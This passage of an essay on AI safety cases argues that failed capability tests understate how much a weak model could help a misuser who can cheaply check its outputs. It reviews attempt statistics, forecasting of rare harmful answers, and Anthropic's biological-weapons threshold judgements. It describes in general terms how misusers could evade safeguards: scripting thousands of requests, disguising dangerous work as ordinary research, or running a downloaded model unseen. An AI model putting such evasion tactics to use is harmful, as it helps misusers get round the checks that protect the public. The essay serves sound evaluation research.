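The conclusion is modest. It concerns what a failed test can show, and it would be true even if nearly every weak model were harmless. The claim that a particular model gives somebody large uplift is much stronger, and it needs four more facts:

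- The model succeeds at the task often enough for the person to afford the attempts.
- The person's check rarely passes a wrong candidate.
- The person couldn't do as well by pairing the same check with ordinary tools.
- The step was holding the person back.

Results in mathematics can't establish any of these four for a harmful task. But even the modest conclusion is a problem for developers, because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A developer who offers a model's failures as evidence must show, for every serious route to harm, that at least one of the four is false.

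### Objections to the argument

Professional mathematicians and computer scientists wrote the evaluators for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and they chose problems that suited the method. Even so, AlphaEvolve found loopholes in some of the evaluators. A person planning harm can't choose a problem to suit the method, and may judge poorly whether their own check works.

Someone misusing a model, however, doesn't need to discover anything. FunSearch had to improve on mathematicians' best results, but a burglar can use a method that locksmiths have known for decades. Peng and Wang's tests on game-playing programs suggested that even a small model can help someone catch up with known methods.

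In software, an attacker can do much of the checking by seeing whether the target program crashes. Even if an expert has to write the check, anyone with a copy can run it afterwards. The objection is stronger where the check is a laboratory test, which needs a skilled person every time.

Ordinary search challenges the claim of uplift more directly. Conventional solvers slightly beat AlphaEvolve on three geometry problems, but random changes did worse than the model on FunSearch's admissible sets. Testers have to measure which result is the better guide to a given harmful task. A developer who compares the model with ordinary search on that task and finds no difference has good evidence of safety. Testing the model alone would not provide that evidence, because its failures would look the same whether or not it improved on ordinary search.

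A company might also notice someone who sends it thousands of requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that screens every request and answer, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Such a company would probably stop a beginner who asked for a thousand versions of an obviously dangerous design before they had received many.

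However, many useful requests aren't obviously dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and the company first released that model with almost all biology questions blocked. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, so a thousand requests to find flaws could come from a careful programmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that even the public version is allowed to look for flaws in source code.

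If the person has downloaded the model, no company sees the requests. In any case, a developer who expects to catch the user is making a control argument, not an inability argument.

The last objection is that one checkable step is not a whole attack. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a person using the model has a 1 percent chance of getting the first one right in a single try and a 50 percent chance for each of the others. The whole plan then works 0.25 percent of the time. If the person can make 300 attempts at the first step and check each one perfectly, that step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the whole plan about 24 percent.

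If the check covers the second step instead, even certain success at that step raises the plan's chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. A quick automatic check helps most when it covers the hardest step. In a cyberattack, it may cover finding and exploiting the flaw, but whether that is the hardest step depends on how well the victim monitors the network. In work on biological weapons, the hardest steps include laboratory work that no quick automatic check covers.

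### How many failures would be enough?

Suppose a developer runs one harmful task 100 times and the model fails every time. The success rate p may still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a run of 100 failures would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.0295

The developer can then say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 percent. Under the statistical rule of three, this upper limit is roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes.

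The left side of that equation is also the chance that a user fails on all 100 attempts. If p is 2.95 percent, a user with 100 attempts and a perfect check succeeds 95 percent of the time. So a tester who sees 100 failures can't tell a harmless model from one that would nearly always work for a user who tried as often as the tester did.

A developer might want to hold a user with 1,000 checked attempts to a 5 percent chance of success. That requires

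1 − (1 − p)^1,000 ≤ 0.05, which gives p ≤ 0.0000513

or about one success in 19,500 attempts. To be 95 percent confident that p is this low, the developer needs n failures in a row, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000513) ≈ 58,400

In general, the developer needs about 58 test attempts for every attempt the user can make, or about 92 if the model succeeds once during the test.

The user's budget limits the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The table shows what it would take to limit a person with $30,000 to a 5 percent chance of success, at three prices for producing and checking one candidate. The first price is one cent, for the program with a nearly free check in the earlier example. The second is the cost of one GPT-5 run in the study of smart contracts, and the third is the cost of a laboratory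 test.

| Price of one checked attempt | Attempts the user can afford | Highest acceptable success rate | Failures in a row the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents | 2.7 million | 1 in 53 million | 159 million |
| $1.22 | 24,600 | 1 in 479,000 | 1.4 million |
| $500 | 60 | 1 in 1,170 | 3,500 |

If the developer pays the same prices as the user, the bill is about $1.75 million in every row, or 58 times the user's budget. A large company can afford that, but it covers only one task and one user. If a hundred such users tried independently, each with a 5 percent chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

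The calculation also assumes that the developer repeats the same task. Safety tests usually contain many tasks with a few attempts at each, and a score of zero on 100 tasks, tried once each, limits only the average success rate across them. A model with a 50 percent success rate on one of those tasks and zero on the other 99 would still score zero half the time.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the user starts from scratch each time. In the earlier example with ten steps, a whole attempt succeeded once in 10 billion tries, a rate low enough to pass any test of this kind, but a user who could check each step needed only about 100 attempts.

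Testing the steps separately helps with both problems. Suppose a task has three steps and the model gets each one right one time in 50. A few hundred attempts at each step are enough to estimate this rate roughly. If the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole task is 1 in 125,000, which would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure directly. Someone who can check every step would need only about 150 attempts, so the developer can estimate how the model would perform for users with and without such checks.

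### Forecasting rare successes

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to look for a pattern in the rare cases and extrapolate it. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A company may test a model on a thousand prompts before release and then receive billions, so it can easily miss an answer that only one prompt in a million produces.

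Their method starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A tester can therefore calculate how likely the model is to give one particular answer to a prompt without waiting for the answer to appear, even if the chance is one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise with the number of prompts, n, according to

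−log p = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that the tester estimates from the ten most successful prompts in a small test. The table uses invented figures, with C = 32, b = 0.30 and logarithms to base 10.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the best prompt gets the answer | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10^16 | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 10^8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
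| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Someone who ran the first thousand prompts once each would probably not see the harmful answer, but the trend suggests that someone with 100,000 prompts will find one that produces it fairly often.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the best result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent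 of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

They also found that the chance of getting the harmful answer at least once could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably. Someone who can recognise the answer can exploit this, like the bookkeeper with her script.

The method may not apply well to inability arguments. The experiment measured how often a model gave a particular piece of harmful information, and two of the four models in the main tests had learned to refuse such requests. An inability argument is about whether the model can do a hard task at all, and Jones and colleagues didn't test whether success at hard tasks follows the same pattern. They also left out users who change their approach after seeing what fails, as FunSearch does.

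Another problem is that the probability of one particular answer is only a lower limit on the success rate, because most questions have many right answers, or at least many ways of wording one. If it is high, it can show that a model is dangerous, but a low figure doesn't establish safety. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the best prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases. Looking for a keyword allows for different wordings, but an answer can contain the keyword and still be wrong.

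All their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase. For now, the method is more useful as an early warning than as evidence that a model can't do something.

### Testing the model with its user's tools

A developer can make a much better inability argument by giving the tested model the same ways to check its proposals that a real user would have. For a flaw in software, that means letting the model run the program and try again. For a design that only a laboratory can test, it means giving the model no more laboratory results than the user could get.

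The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues partly does this. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player knows an attack has worked when it finds the hidden string, and a computer can grade the result. Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to give the model tools such as a web browser, and to keep improving the prompts and surrounding software until further work brings little gain.

Goemans and colleagues start with the attacks that take the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a concern for other attacks. But that order can be wrong when results are easy to check. A weak model may be more useful for a task that people find difficult but can easily test than for a simple task that nobody can test without being caught.

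Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, drew up a checklist of ways this kind of cyber argument can fail. It covers errors in logic, uncertainty about the future, missing risks and the biases of people who write safety cases. One entry gives "low-skill but persistent attackers" as an example, but none deals with attackers who can check the model's answers.

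An omission of this sort can make an inability argument look much stronger than it is. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the template with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, a developer needs to be about 99.3 percent confident in each to be 95 percent confident in all seven. Suppose the developer adds an eighth independent component, which states that no likely user has a check that would make the model's rare successes useful. If the developer is 80 percent confident in it, confidence in all eight falls to 76 percent.

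Testers should also report how success rises with the number of attempts, as Brown and colleagues did with their coverage figures, and how much those attempts cost. The number of attempts is one of the simplest measures of the extra effort that Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety warns about.

Current templates pay little attention to the number of attempts, and the main text by Goemans and colleagues doesn't set one. They suggest that testers can put limited effort into drawing out a model's abilities when the attacker is unsophisticated, and more when the attacker is skilled. That is reasonable for fine-tuning or for building complicated software around the model, but less so for repetition, because a beginner can run a script that asks the same question a thousand times.

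Clymer and colleagues assume the opposite of filtered uplift. In their example, novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing useful from making more. They suppose experts have put the limit at three successful requests a day. At that rate, collecting a thousand candidates takes 11 months, while a script could do it in an afternoon.

They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and recommend a cautiously high number. For a step with an automatic check, that would be in the thousands. Their approach may still suit the cases they had in mind, where a beginner needs advice over several weeks and has no quick way to test it.

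The number of attempts that testers allow should depend on who the attacker is. Goemans and colleagues sort attackers by skill, from a non-technical novice to a well-funded state. An inability argument also needs to specify each group's money, time and access to equipment. If a laboratory test costs $500, a novice with $30,000 can check 60 candidates, while a group with $3 million can check 6,000. The same model could be safe in the novice's hands but useful to the better-funded group, and a developer who publishes only one success rate can't distinguish these cases.

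The hardest requirement is a comparison with what the same person could do without the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring how well people of different skill levels do using only an internet search. They caution that study volunteers may not have the same motivation or practical limits as real attackers.

Clymer and colleagues put the comparison into a formula. Their example starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities, so it isn't an inability argument, but the calculation works for one too. In simplified form, it is

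uplift = a × D × (P_with − P_without)

Here a is the number of serious attempts people make each year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, and P_with and P_without are the average chances of success with and without the model. Each average comes from a curve that shows how the chance of success rises with the time a person puts in, weighted by how much time people are willing to spend. If 100 people try each year, a success does $10 million of damage, and the model raises the average chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, the uplift is $3 million a year.

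Time spent is a better measure than a test score because it allows for failed attempts. To capture filtered uplift, the curve for people with the model would have to include what they could do with a check, and the curve for people without the model would have to include what they could do with the same check and ordinary search tools. Otherwise, the developer might attribute to the model something the check and a free solver could have done, or attribute to the solver something only the model could do.

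### Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it relies on safeguards for CB-1. The public Fable versions block many biology requests, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos versions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For CB-2, the company still makes an inability judgement. It decided in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and in November that Mythos 5.2 was too.

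A model below CB-2 may still give uplift. When Anthropic placed the earlier Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, it called the judgement much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's reasons include the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. In tests where experts and non-experts tried to plan an attack, people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Reviewers found figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some that were guesses. Anthropic describes the research needed for a new weapon as open-ended and hard to verify.

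This is partly an argument that the user has no good check, which is the right kind of argument to make. If it takes an expert to tell the model's good ideas from its bad ones, a thousand more ideas won't replace the expert. The argument is less convincing for a well-funded team, the kind Anthropic's threshold concerns, than for a beginner, because such a team could pay for laboratory tests and hire competent people to review the model's ideas.

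One of Anthropic's exercises gives some idea of what competent people can do with a model's help. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the general biologists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists, and the best general team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists had a small advantage because they noticed technical problems the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no comparison group working without it.

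The automatic tests come closer to measuring filtered uplift. In one test, Mythos 5.1 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the measurements for others, and designed new sequences to score as highly as possible. It made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of computing and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Anthropic compared the results with those of 57 skilled people.

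The company's thresholds for this test use the model's average score. On the prediction task, that average was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of the model's eight attempts beat every participant. A user who could recognise the best attempt would get its score, not the average. The user could identify the best prediction attempt by holding back some of the measurements and testing each attempt on them, but for the design task they would have to make the sequences and measure them.

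Eight attempts are also very few. If a model failed a pass/fail task eight times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 31 percent. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, puts the price of a million tokens at $50. At that price, a person with $30,000 could pay for 600 attempts of a million tokens each. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model. They ask Anthropic to give the model more computing power or show how its score changes with the amount of computing power.

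Anthropic did try a version with feedback, a small version of FunSearch's loop. Mythos 5.1 received reports of eight earlier attempts by an older model, along with their scores, and tried to improve on them. It did better on every measure, but it also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

In another test, Mythos 5.1 acted as a check by predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell, used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Anthropic notes that such predictions can raise the share of laboratory experiments that succeed. Using only its own knowledge, the model did better than a standard prediction program used by itself. An inability argument requires this comparison with ordinary tools, although the test covers only one property of a harmless virus.

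Safety tests can have faulty evaluators too. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automatic biology tests, partly because the grading can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. Wrongly passing a design makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and wrongly rejecting one makes it look safer.

The outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2. They mainly object that the decision depends heavily on a few experts' opinions. Only three of those experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. The reviewers also want outsiders to check the evidence that Anthropic hasn't published.

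The results for Mythos 5.2 were slightly stronger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as more original than they were.

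Mowshowitz agrees that this small improvement is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back, and doubts that Anthropic's method will reveal this in advance. A better automatic check could be one such way. It would make the model more useful to people who had the check, without changing the model, so a test the developer ran before release could become out of date.
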